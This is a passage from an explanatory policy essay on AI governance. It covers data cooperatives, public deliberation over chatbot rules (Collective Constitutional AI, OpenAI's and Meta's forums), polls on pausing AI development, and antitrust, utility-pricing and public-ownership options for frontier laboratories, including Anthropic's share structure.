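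The largest payment so far came from a lawsuit. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle claims over its downloading of pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the case gives authors little power over developers who buy their books.

Data trusts and cooperatives would let individuals bargain together over their data. In a trust, people hand control of their data to a trustee with a legal duty to act in their interest. In a cooperative, they own the organisation, as members of a credit union do. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, ran trust pilots in 2019 on wildlife trade, food waste and city data, and the Swiss cooperative MIDATA lets members choose which studies may use their health records. These arrangements suit records that somebody can withhold, but are much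 harder to apply to text already on the web.

### Who gains from open data, and who from strict rules

The scaling law suggests that open datasets would improve model quality least for the largest companies, even though those companies have the most chips to exploit them. Suppose a university with 200 billion tokens and a company with 15 trillion each add the same two trillion tokens of equally good text. The loss of the university's model falls by 0.14 and that of the company's model by 0.003. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the extra training takes about 58,000 chip-hours, or $117,000 at $2 an hour, which many universities could afford.

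The worry is more justified about money. A tiny improvement may be worth more to a company with a billion users than a large one is to a university, and the company owes the contributors nothing. Microsoft and OpenAI both helped fund the Harvard project. Its first release allowed only non-commercial use, under terms that the Institutional Data Initiative's *Institutional Books 1.0* describes as provisional. Non-commercial terms exclude start-ups as well as large companies.

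Contributors could instead ask for reciprocity, letting anyone use the data on condition that they share the result. Wikipedia's licence has such a clause for adapted text. GPT-NL's developers left Wikipedia out of their training data because they feared the clause might oblige them to release their model on the same terms. Open Future thinks that reading is almost certainly wrong. If Open Future is right, the developers gave up a very good source unnecessarily, and Wikipedia's volunteers cannot make companies share models trained on their work.

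Strict permission rules have the opposite problem, because they favour developers who can pay. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay about $60 million a year for Reddit's posts, five times the estimated chip cost of the main Apertus run. The money went to Reddit, not to the people who wrote the posts. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying a training set's writers even low wages would cost billions of dollars. If every developer had to pay that, Google probably could, but the Swiss universities could not.

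Of these options, combining opt-outs with a levy seems least likely to entrench the leading developers, because a public model with no revenue would not owe the levy. This combination would be harder to run than Open Future's proposal, which would replace the opt-out altogether.

### Data that developers can make or collect themselves

Control over existing text matters less if developers can train models without that text. Synthetic data, which models generate, already helps developers do this, and it accounts for much of MixtureVitae's strength. A developer can also have a model rewrite a protected article and then train on the new version.

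Nguyen and colleagues require any model that generates training text to have a permissive licence, but such a model may itself have learned from unlicensed books. Kandpal and colleagues exclude machine-written text for this reason. Van Oort and colleagues allow it only where they can trace the facts to a lawful source. For example, they turned entries in Wikidata, a free database, into Dutch sentences and had a model improve the wording. This produces more text but adds no knowledge, because a model cannot supply information it was never given, such as a Māori elder's pronunciation or the result of yesterday's council vote.

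Closed services' records of user conversations may weaken outsiders' control more, because website owners' opt-outs do not cover them. In 2025 Anthropic began training on chats from consumers who did not opt out. Reinforcement learning further reduces the need for human writing, because a program can check whether code runs or a proof is valid.

Users themselves could bargain over their conversations with chatbots. European data protection law lets them request a copy of the personal data they have provided and pass it to someone else, so a trust or cooperative could in principle collect chats from willing members and offer them for training a public model. It would first have to remove a great deal of private information, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses, their colleagues and their children.

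## Giving the public a say in how AI is built

People who pool their recordings or chats can decide who trains on them, but that doesn't give them control over what the finished model does. Leo XIV wants communities to debate the ethics of these systems openly. In the past few years, several AI companies have experimented with asking ordinary people what they think.

The questions companies put to the public matter a great deal. The public might influence how a model behaves, such as whether a chatbot gives its opinion on abortion; where people use AI, such as in classrooms, job interviews or the police; or whether anyone builds stronger models, and how fast. Developers mostly decide how models behave, while schools, employers and governments have a good deal of control over where people use them. A few laboratories and their investors set the pace of development, which is the subject of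 Leo's complaint about a race.

### How a deliberative process works

An ordinary poll collects the opinions people already have, and many people have none about AI agents or training runs. In a deliberative process, a small sample of the public gets time and information before giving their views. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, describe such a process as taking in a question and a population and producing a decision.

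Organisers invite people at random, then choose among those who accept so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and region. Participants get briefing material with the arguments for and against each proposal, ideally checked by outside advisers. They discuss the proposals in small groups, draw up questions, and put them to experts who disagree with one another. Then they vote or fill in a survey. The sponsor should say publicly which recommendations it will follow and why it rejects the others, because otherwise a company can use the process for publicity and ignore the results.

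Governments have used citizens' assemblies for difficult decisions. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion. Parliament took up the question, and voters removed the ban in a referendum in May 2018.

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses a version called deliberative polling, in which participants answer the same questions before and after the discussion. A control group answers them twice without joining the discussion. If support for a proposal rises by 13 points among participants and by 3 points in the control group, the deliberation probably accounts for about 10 points of the rise.

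Critics often object that the samples are tiny. For a random sample of n people, of whom a share p give some answer, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If opinion is evenly split, the margin of error is 5.5 percentage points for a sample of 319 people and 3.1 for 1,000. The size of the country hardly matters, so 1,000 people can represent the United States about as well as they can represent Belgium. A more serious problem is that people who accept an invitation to spend hours discussing AI are probably more interested in it than their neighbours, and the margin of error does not account for this.

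### From public statements to a trained model

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that looks for ways to involve the public in decisions about technology, trained a chatbot on rules that members of the public had written. Huang, Liao and colleagues believe it was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

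The team recruited 1,002 American adults, screening out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The team supplied 21 example statements, and participants had to cast 30 votes before adding any. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team then removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

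Irrelevant statements included demands that the model couldn't meet by changing its answers, such as reporting illegal activity. A demand that Anthropic stop building larger models would presumably have counted as irrelevant for the same reason.

A program sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. The team scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

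score = a₁ × a₂

If 90 per cent of the larger group and 50 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 76 per cent of all participants agree with it, but it scores only 0.45. A statement that 86 per cent of each group agree with scores 0.74. The team kept the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. That put the cut-off at 0.723, so the first statement would fail and the second would pass.

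*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, welcomes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI but cautions that it involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly addresses this, because a large group cannot outvote a smaller one that disagrees. But it protects only the groups that the program detects. Suppose a religious minority makes up 5 per cent of each of two opinion groups and unanimously rejects a statement that everyone else accepts. The statement would still score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and pass easily.

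The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then used Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model first criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles. It then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. These choices train a second model to score answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to earn higher scores.

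The team trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
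|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo points) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness or harmfulness (Elo points) | 0 | 22 |

The two models were about equally capable. The 22-point Elo gap means raters would pick one model over the other about 53 per cent of the time, and it was only just statistically significant. It is unclear which model the gap favours, because the measure is labelled "harmlessness" in the paper's text but "harmfulness" in its table.

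The clearest difference was in social bias. One test uses questions that can't be answered from the information given, to check whether a model relies on stereotypes instead. The model trained on the public's constitution relied on them less in all nine categories, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. It also stated established facts on controversial subjects more readily. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

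These results suggest that the public's principles changed the model's behaviour with little or no loss of ability. They don't show that the model follows the principles, which Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any particular principle. Huang's team also trained only one model on each constitution, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

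A bigger limitation is that the process leaves the hardest questions unanswered. With a cut-off near 0.72, a statement needs support from about 85 per cent of each group. Principles such as honesty and respect can reach that level, but one about how to discuss euthanasia might well not. The participants also didn't say what the model should do when two principles conflict, so the team left those trade-offs to the model.

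### What OpenAI did with the answers

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI instead asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge specific chatbot answers. Each person looked at 5 to 20 requests, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

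The 80 per cent figure is an imperfect measure of support for the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that its ranking model had earlier been trained on human preference data, which may partly explain its agreement with people.

Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI's staff reviewed. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Many participants also wanted content tailored to particular people or groups, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. It put off deciding whether to allow erotica for consenting adults.

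OpenAI had a good reason to refuse tailored political content. Participants judged one answer at a time, but a message that looks harmless in a single chat could be dangerous if somebody sends ten million versions. In a deliberative process, participants could have heard this argument and voted again. OpenAI didn't take the final proposals back to participants, and lists this as a limitation of the study.

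*CoVal*, a follow-up study by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), shows how much people disagree about how a chatbot should answer. It used about 15,000 criteria, many written by the original participants, to score answers to 986 prompts. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary and another wanted the relevant Islamic context. The researchers then asked 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. The scores predicted which of two answers an individual would prefer a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They matched the crowd's average ranking about 75 per cent of the time. A company can therefore estimate the average preference fairly well and still often be wrong about what an individual user wants.

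One answer is to let users adjust the model, which OpenAI also does. That works for tone, but not for rules that affect other people, such as bystanders or the targets of a political campaign.

OpenAI keeps the final decision on changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose changes and that a broad group of staff approves them. Public feedback is one of several sources of ideas. According to the 2025 study, public input is also less likely to change higher-ranking rules, so people have the least influence over the rules that users can't override.

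### Meta's forums

Meta and Stanford have come closest to full deliberation. Their 2023 forum on chatbots had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. A 2024 forum on AI agents had 887 participants from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* lists the forum's questions. Stanford recruited each country's sample separately, and with about 177 people per country, each sample has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

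In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed AI glasses, which can record and interpret whatever the wearer sees. They met by video on a Stanford platform that used AI to manage the speaking order, encourage quiet people and step in if anyone was uncivil. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published the levels of support and opposition before and after the discussions.

| Proposal | Support | Opposition |
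|---|---|---|
| Glasses always process the surroundings and decide what to capture | 18% → 16% | 55% → 73% |
| The wearer controls processing and capture | 73% → 86% | 9% → 3% |
| Workplaces and schools set their own rules | 63% → 80% | 21% → 9% |
| Governments decide how people use the glasses in public | 32% → 39% | 49% → 46% |
| No rules on use in public | 36% → 24% | 48% → 65% |

Support for the first proposal hardly changed, but many people who had been undecided came to oppose it. The average rating for government rules barely moved, so support for them seems to have grown mostly because fewer people answered "don't know".

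Participants rated each proposal separately, so some of the results are hard to reconcile. After deliberation, 68 per cent wanted people to decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public, but 65 per cent opposed having no rules. Meta could cite the first figure to argue against regulation, which a regulator could defend with the second. The forum's five options for who should decide were users, companies, governments, the AI assistant and nobody, none of which would keep the glasses off the market.

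The same month, a forum on AI agents involved six companies (Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash) and 503 people in the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants liked agents for low-risk tasks but were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to using agents for these riskier tasks if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms rather than guess. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists these findings but doesn't mention any product changes. Stanford planned a second industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies.

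By Meta's account, the earlier forums had some effect. Its *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credits that forum with helping a design team choose a more neutral default for AI agents, though outsiders can't tell what the team would have chosen otherwise. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, Meta responded to criticism by promising to publish more about how it uses the results, and Stanford promised to hold calls with past participants to explain what had happened. These promises create a modest duty to respond, but they don't oblige Meta to follow any recommendation.

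### Governments and global dialogues

Governments can also sponsor public deliberation on AI. In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the EU's Council, it brought together 60 randomly selected residents over three weekends to advise on AI policy. The Living Library, a digest of governance research, describes proposals for a global citizens' assembly on AI and for cheaper alternatives, such as linking local dialogues or adding AI to the agenda of assemblies on other subjects.

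The Collective Intelligence Project runs an international survey several times a year in which people answer questions and vote on one another's ideas. Companies, governments and campaigners can all submit questions, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*. The ninth round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, and 36.6 per cent of them agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project stresses that this is not a representative opinion poll, and with an average of 16 people per country it could hardly be one. (The UN's similarly named Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, is a diplomatic meeting.)

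### Grading how much power changes hands

Because a company can call almost any consultation democratic, Ovadya and colleagues grade each process by how much power it takes from whoever would otherwise decide alone. Their scale is modelled on the one used for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A company writes its own rules |
| 1 | Advises | Collective Constitutional AI; Meta's forums |
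| 2 | Produces rules that apply unless the company vetoes them by a procedure set in advance | Possible for Collective Constitutional AI, had Anthropic fixed its criteria beforehand |
| 3 | Produces binding rules | The same process with a commitment to adopt the result |
| 4 | Starts automatically under set conditions and produces binding rules | A vote required before each new model's release |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to hold such processes | A permanent system of public bodies with checks on one another |

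Anthropic's experiment counts as Level 1 because the company decided afterwards what to do with the results. It used one of the public's clauses to train a model that it later released. OpenAI's 2025 study would also be Level 1. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions to remove posts, reaches Level 4 because its rulings on individual posts are binding, but its members are not a representative sample of any population. A high level therefore doesn't guarantee a good process. Ovadya and colleagues also assess whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether the company can legally bind itself.

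They argue that companies have good reasons to give up some power, since public processes can cost much less than changes forced by regulation or antitrust law. Two of them worked at Meta, and several others build or study tools for public deliberation, so they have an interest in the idea's success. But their scale is also useful to critics, because it makes it harder for a company to present public advice as public control.

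They also suggest that the decisions that most deserve a public process are those that affect third parties, that people can't easily opt out of, and that are important enough to justify the effort. The pace of frontier development meets all three conditions. A chatbot's tone hardly meets any, because a user who dislikes it can choose another chatbot or change a setting. So far, companies have mostly consulted the public about decisions like tone, which need public input less.

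### What people say about the pace

The best-known public demand about the pace of AI development is the Statement on Superintelligence, a petition the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. The ban would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* argues that AI tools can help people flourish without superintelligence, and that companies are pursuing a dangerous technology without broad public consent.

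Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex among the signatories of a call to ban AI superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* puts the total at more than 50,000, including five Nobel laureates. The signatories span an unusually wide political range, but they selected themselves, so they are a weaker guide to public opinion than a random sample of 1,000 people would be.

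A reader commenting on plex's (2025) forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* quoted a poll in which 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, and only 5 per cent supported the status quo of "fast, unregulated development". The wording of both options favours caution, because few people would want something built before it is proven safe and few defenders of current practice would call it unregulated.

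Gallup offered a more balanced choice in a spring 2025 survey of 3,128 American adults. Eighty per cent preferred that the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, and 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development even with fewer rules. This is strong evidence that Americans would accept some delay for safety, though it doesn't show that they want a pause.

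Two American polls from April 2023 show how much wording affects support for a pause in AI development. YouGov mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, and 69 per cent of respondents supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Rethink Priorities, a research group, told people that experts disagreed about a pause, and 51 per cent supported it. Both polls found a majority in favour, but the second majority looks small enough for a campaign to overturn. Neither pollster asked what the United States should do if China kept going, which is the objection that President Trump and many others raise.

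The statement doesn't define "strong public buy-in", which would be hard to do. Stanford's forums asked people in nine countries whether AI had a positive effect on their lives. After deliberation, 88.7 per cent of Nigerians said yes in 2024 but only 47.2 per cent of Americans did in 2025. A worldwide vote on superintelligence might come out very differently from an American one, although people who like today's chatbots may not want superintelligence.

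Whether people vote before or after deliberating also matters. All ten national samples became more positive about AI during the forums, by between 1 and 12 points. Supporters of deliberation would say people had learned something. Sceptics might point out that an AI company paid for the forums, though an advisory committee had vetted the briefing materials for the one on glasses. A government trying to meet the statement's second condition would have to choose between opinion before and after deliberation, and would probably be tempted to choose whichever better supported its plans.

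American opinion is also moving. Before deliberation, the share of American participants who saw a positive effect fell from 49.8 per cent in 2023 to 38.2 per cent in 2025. That drop of 11.6 points is larger than chance would easily produce in samples of this size. In the answers given after deliberation, the drop between the two years was 7.2 points (the report gives 9.7, but that doesn't match its own percentages), which is about as large as chance could explain.

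### Could a public process set the pace?

There seems to be no case so far in which a deliberative process changed how large a model a company trained or how quickly it did so. OpenAI asked the public about its models' answers and Meta asked about glasses and agents, but neither asked about the size of models or the speed of training. The Collective Intelligence Project, which has helped run several of these exercises, writes in *Democracy and AI* that oversight exists in principle but that "usable leverage remains limited".

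Money is not the main obstacle to giving the public a say. In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Nearly 1,000 had applied, according to OpenAI's *Collective Alignment*. A national assembly costs more. Climate Assembly UK, which brought together 108 people over several weekends in 2020, had a budget of £520,000, or about £4,800 per member. The whole budget was less than a thousandth of the estimated $890 million in chip time for a training run like Grok 4's.

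Time is a more serious constraint. The Irish assembly first met 19 months before the referendum on abortion, while OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in eight and a half months. Even Stanford's much smaller forum on glasses, which met in November 2025, did not produce its report until the following June. An assembly that had to approve each new model would usually be discussing one that its developer had already replaced.

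Ovadya and colleagues reply that new tools, including AI, can speed up democratic processes. A better answer may be to have the public set rules in advance. Under Kaplan's pacing proposal, laboratories would agree not to cross certain capability limits until their safety work reached certain milestones. An assembly could spend a year deciding how much risk is acceptable at each limit, and engineers could then apply its decision in a day. The public can't judge whether a particular test of a model is reliable, but it would only have to decide how cautious to be, which it can do reasonably well.

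Competition between companies is harder to overcome. A laboratory that let citizens halt its training runs would risk losing its lead to one that didn't. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, companies find it easier to stop when each can quickly see that the other has stopped. A binding public vote would be highly visible, and a company couldn't quietly go back on it. Ovadya and colleagues similarly suggest that democratic processes can help a developer signal good intentions. This could only work if the vote were binding, at Level 3 or above, since rivals would have no reason to rely on advice that the company may ignore.

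Some people would leave these decisions to elected governments, which already have the authority to bind every company in a country. Ovadya and colleagues answer that companies know more, can act faster and operate across borders, and that some governments are not very democratic. That is a reasonable case for consulting the public about how a chatbot behaves. It is a weaker case for consulting them about the pace of AI development, because a company's promise lasts only as long as its owners and directors allow. An assembly's decision about pace would probably need to be backed by law or some other means of controlling the company.

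## Competition law, utility rules and public ownership

Governments have dealt with dominant companies for well over a century, and they don't need a company's consent. They can block a merger, break up a firm, tell it whom to serve and at what price, or buy it. Legislators designed most of these tools for railways, oil and telephones, and regulators have so far used only a few of them on frontier AI.

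### Setting rules in advance

US competition law, known as antitrust law, mostly takes effect after the harm is done. An agency has to define a market, prove in court that a company broke the law in that market, and then propose a remedy. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge decided on remedies in September 2025, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, GPT-4 and GPT-5.

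Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, prefer rules set in advance, like those for railways, power companies and telephone networks. They divide AI into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. New applications appear often, but a few firms control the layers underneath. Narechania has also argued that machine learning tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve the market more cheaply than two. If a model costs $1 billion to train and has 100 million users, the training cost is $10 per user. If two firms each train such a model and split the users evenly, the cost is $20 per user. Where a natural monopoly exists, regulating the developer makes more sense than breaking it up.

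Narechania and Sitaraman reject the objection that AI moves too fast to regulate, because they think the industry's basic structure is stable. That structure has proved more stable for chips and cloud computing than for models. Sitaraman concedes in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that DeepSeek surprised the American giants with a fraction of their resources. A rule written in 2024 for the leading model developers might now cover the wrong companies, while a rule for the leading cloud providers would still cover Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

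The main remedies need different authorities to act. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department both enforce antitrust law. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition law in the UK, and the European Commission does so for the EU.

| Remedy | Who could act, and on what power | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking mergers | The FTC or Justice Department under the Clayton Act; the Commission; the CMA | The two firms stay independent |
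| Banning exclusive deals | The same agencies, which in the US usually need a court order | Laboratories can use other clouds, and phone makers can offer other assistants |
| Separating clouds or chips from models | Congress by statute, or a court after a finding of monopoly | The owner of the data centres no longer competes with its customers |
| Equal terms for all customers | A regulator with powers from the legislature, such as the Commission under the EU's Digital Markets Act | Rivals get the same price and service as the owner's own laboratory |
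| Interoperability | The same regulators | Customers can switch supplier without rebuilding their systems |
| Regulated prices | A utility commission that Congress would have to create | Prices follow costs |

Merger control is faster than most antitrust work, because agencies can act before a deal closes. In December 2021 the FTC sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose chip designs Nvidia's rivals also use, and Nvidia dropped the deal two months later. But AI companies can get most of the benefits of a merger without merging. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up, and paid to license its models. The CMA decided this counted as a merger but cleared it.

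Courts can ban exclusive deals for AI products in antitrust cases that began over other products. In the Google search case, the judge barred the company from making exclusive contracts to distribute its Gemini assistant.

Separation has a precedent in the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped American railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves. Congress feared that a railway with its own coal mine would treat rival mines unfairly. A cloud company with its own AI laboratory has a similar temptation to favour that laboratory when chips are scarce. Separation would also have a drawback, because chip designers and model developers learn from each other. Separate companies can still work closely together by contract, as Anthropic and Amazon's chip unit do, but Google would lose the advantage of having both in one company.

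### What Europe and Britain have done

The Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, told the White House that it welcomed a joint statement on AI competition by the American, British and EU authorities. Since then the EU has done the most to turn such principles into rules. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should count as "gatekeepers", which would bring them under the Digital Markets Act. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services the same access to Android phones that Gemini has. It is also investigating Meta under ordinary competition law for shutting rival chatbots out of WhatsApp. The EU's Data Act bans fees for leaving a cloud provider from January 2027.

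Britain can impose rules on companies that the CMA designates as having "strategic market status". The CMA gave Google that status in search, including its AI-generated summaries, in October 2025. In January 2026 it proposed letting publishers keep their articles out of those summaries. An earlier CMA inquiry into cloud computing had recommended considering the same status for Amazon and Microsoft.

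These measures would help a start-up reach customers or switch cloud providers. They would have little effect on who trains frontier models, or how fast, because they apply to the businesses around the model.

A duty to serve everyone on equal terms also suits cloud providers better than model developers. An equal-access rule for models would need an exception for dangerous ones such as Claude Mythos Preview, and someone other than the developer would have to decide when the exception applied.

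### Setting a price for computing power

Regulators of electricity companies usually set prices from costs. Applied to a data centre, their formula is

price = (running costs + depreciation + r × capital) / chip-hours sold

where r is the rate of return that the regulator allows. Suppose a centre with 100,000 chips cost $4 billion to build, spends $300 million a year on power and staff, and has to replace its equipment after five years. Depreciation is then $800 million a year, and an 8 per cent return adds $320 million. If customers use the chips 80 per cent of the time, they buy about 700 million chip-hours, and the price is $2.03 an hour. If the chips are obsolete after three years, depreciation rises to $1.33 billion and the price to $2.79. The regulator's guess about the life of a chip therefore moves the price by more than a third.

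Profit under this formula also grows with capital, which is a more awkward problem. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that a regulated company has a reason to overinvest if its allowed return exceeds its cost of capital. Such a rule could make AI cheaper but still reward companies for building more data centres, so it would not suit people who want to end the race.

### Control without ownership

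Cloud companies can influence a laboratory without buying it, which makes merger law hard to apply. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) draws on internal documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. It makes no finding that anyone broke the law.

The report's public evidence is most complete for Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to use Microsoft as its only cloud provider, and Microsoft later built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI. By late 2024 Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion. It held an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI vanished overnight,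 "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". A laboratory in that position can't easily threaten to leave, since its partner owns the machines and could continue the work without it.

Investments of this kind cost a cloud company less than they appear to, because much of the money comes back. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a laboratory that must spend it all on the company's cloud, and providing that computing costs the company $2.5 billion. It has then paid $2.5 billion for a stake that would cost an ordinary investor $4 billion. Anthropic committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google, more than the $2.55 billion Google had invested.

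The FTC staff also describe terms involving companies they could not name for confidentiality reasons. At least one laboratory could not release a new model through its own service until the model was on its partner's cloud. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs.

In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Microsoft had gained "material influence" over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained actual control. Under UK law, a change from influence to control can count as a merger, but the CMA found no such change and so had no merger to review. Microsoft could therefore have considerable influence over a leading AI laboratory for years without giving merger authorities a reason to act.

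OpenAI has since loosened these ties by finding other suppliers. Microsoft gave up exclusivity in January 2025 and, in October, its right to make the first offer for OpenAI's new computing needs, although OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A laboratory with enough money can apparently negotiate an end to its dependence on one cloud provider, but it still depends on the few companies that can supply computing at that scale. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing showed $417 billion in future leases of computing and infrastructure.

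Regulators could ban exclusive and equal-release clauses without restricting the investments themselves. American regulators have disagreed about how worrying such partnerships are. When the staff report came out, Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said in a press release that they can "create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need. Andrew Ferguson, who took over as chair within days, dissented in part and stressed AI's promise for innovation and growth (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025).

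### Public stakes, wealth funds and nationalisation

Owning shares can bring a government money, control or both, and two American deals from 2025 show that it can get one with little of the other. In June the government received a single "golden share" in US Steel, which pays nothing but lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. In August it took about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel in return for $8.9 billion, most of it in grants it had already promised. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

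A golden share in an AI laboratory could carry a veto over training runs above an agreed limit. This would cost taxpayers almost nothing and give the public the kind of say that company-run forums don't. But the share would be difficult to get, because the government would need power over the laboratory, such as a legal requirement for a licence to train. The US government could demand its share in US Steel because it had the power to block the company's sale to a Japanese buyer.

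Wealth funds spread the profits of AI instead. Norway's state fund already owns shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and thousands of other companies. But the sums per person can be small. If an American fund held 10 per cent of a company worth $1 trillion and paid out 3 per cent of its holding each year, every American would receive about $9 a year. A fund also gives the state a financial interest in the company's growth, which conflicts with its role as regulator.

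Nationalisation would give governments the most control. In the United States it would take an act of Congress, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the steel mills on his own authority. The Constitution would also require fair compensation. Warwick Business School finds public ownership appealing in principle but expects innovation to stay in the private sector. A stronger objection is that a government that owns a laboratory can still race to develop frontier AI. Public ownership would remove the commercial motive for racing but might strengthen the military one, and Leo XIV objects to both.

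### Companies with a mission of their own

Some laboratories have tried to protect a public purpose through their corporate structure. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people they affect. Anthropic was about to become the most valuable company of this type, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). The duty is hard to enforce because Delaware law allows only shareholders to sue over it, so someone who loses a job to AI, or whose hospital suffers an attack, has no standing. In a listed company, even shareholders need a stake of 2 per cent or $2 million, whichever is less.

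*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the five classes of shares that Anthropic's October 2026 filing adds. The public can buy only Class A shares, which together carry at most 49.9 per cent of the vote. A single Class F share, which the seven co-founders hold through a company, carries the other 50.1 per cent on almost every question. Amazon, Google and other partners hold mostly Class N shares, which have no votes. A wealth fund that bought every share on sale to the public would still lose any vote on which most of the founders agreed.

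The seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the vote but own roughly 10 per cent of the company. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, and Lichtenberg puts 846.8 million shares at about 5 per cent of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake, which would leave the seven with about 2 per cent of the company and the same share of the vote.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to protect Anthropic's mission. Its single share has no claim on profits and elects a majority of the board. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. They can resist investors in ways ordinary directors can't. But trustees choose their own successors, with no role for voters or public officials. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can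 overrule the trust, and interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow development on its own.

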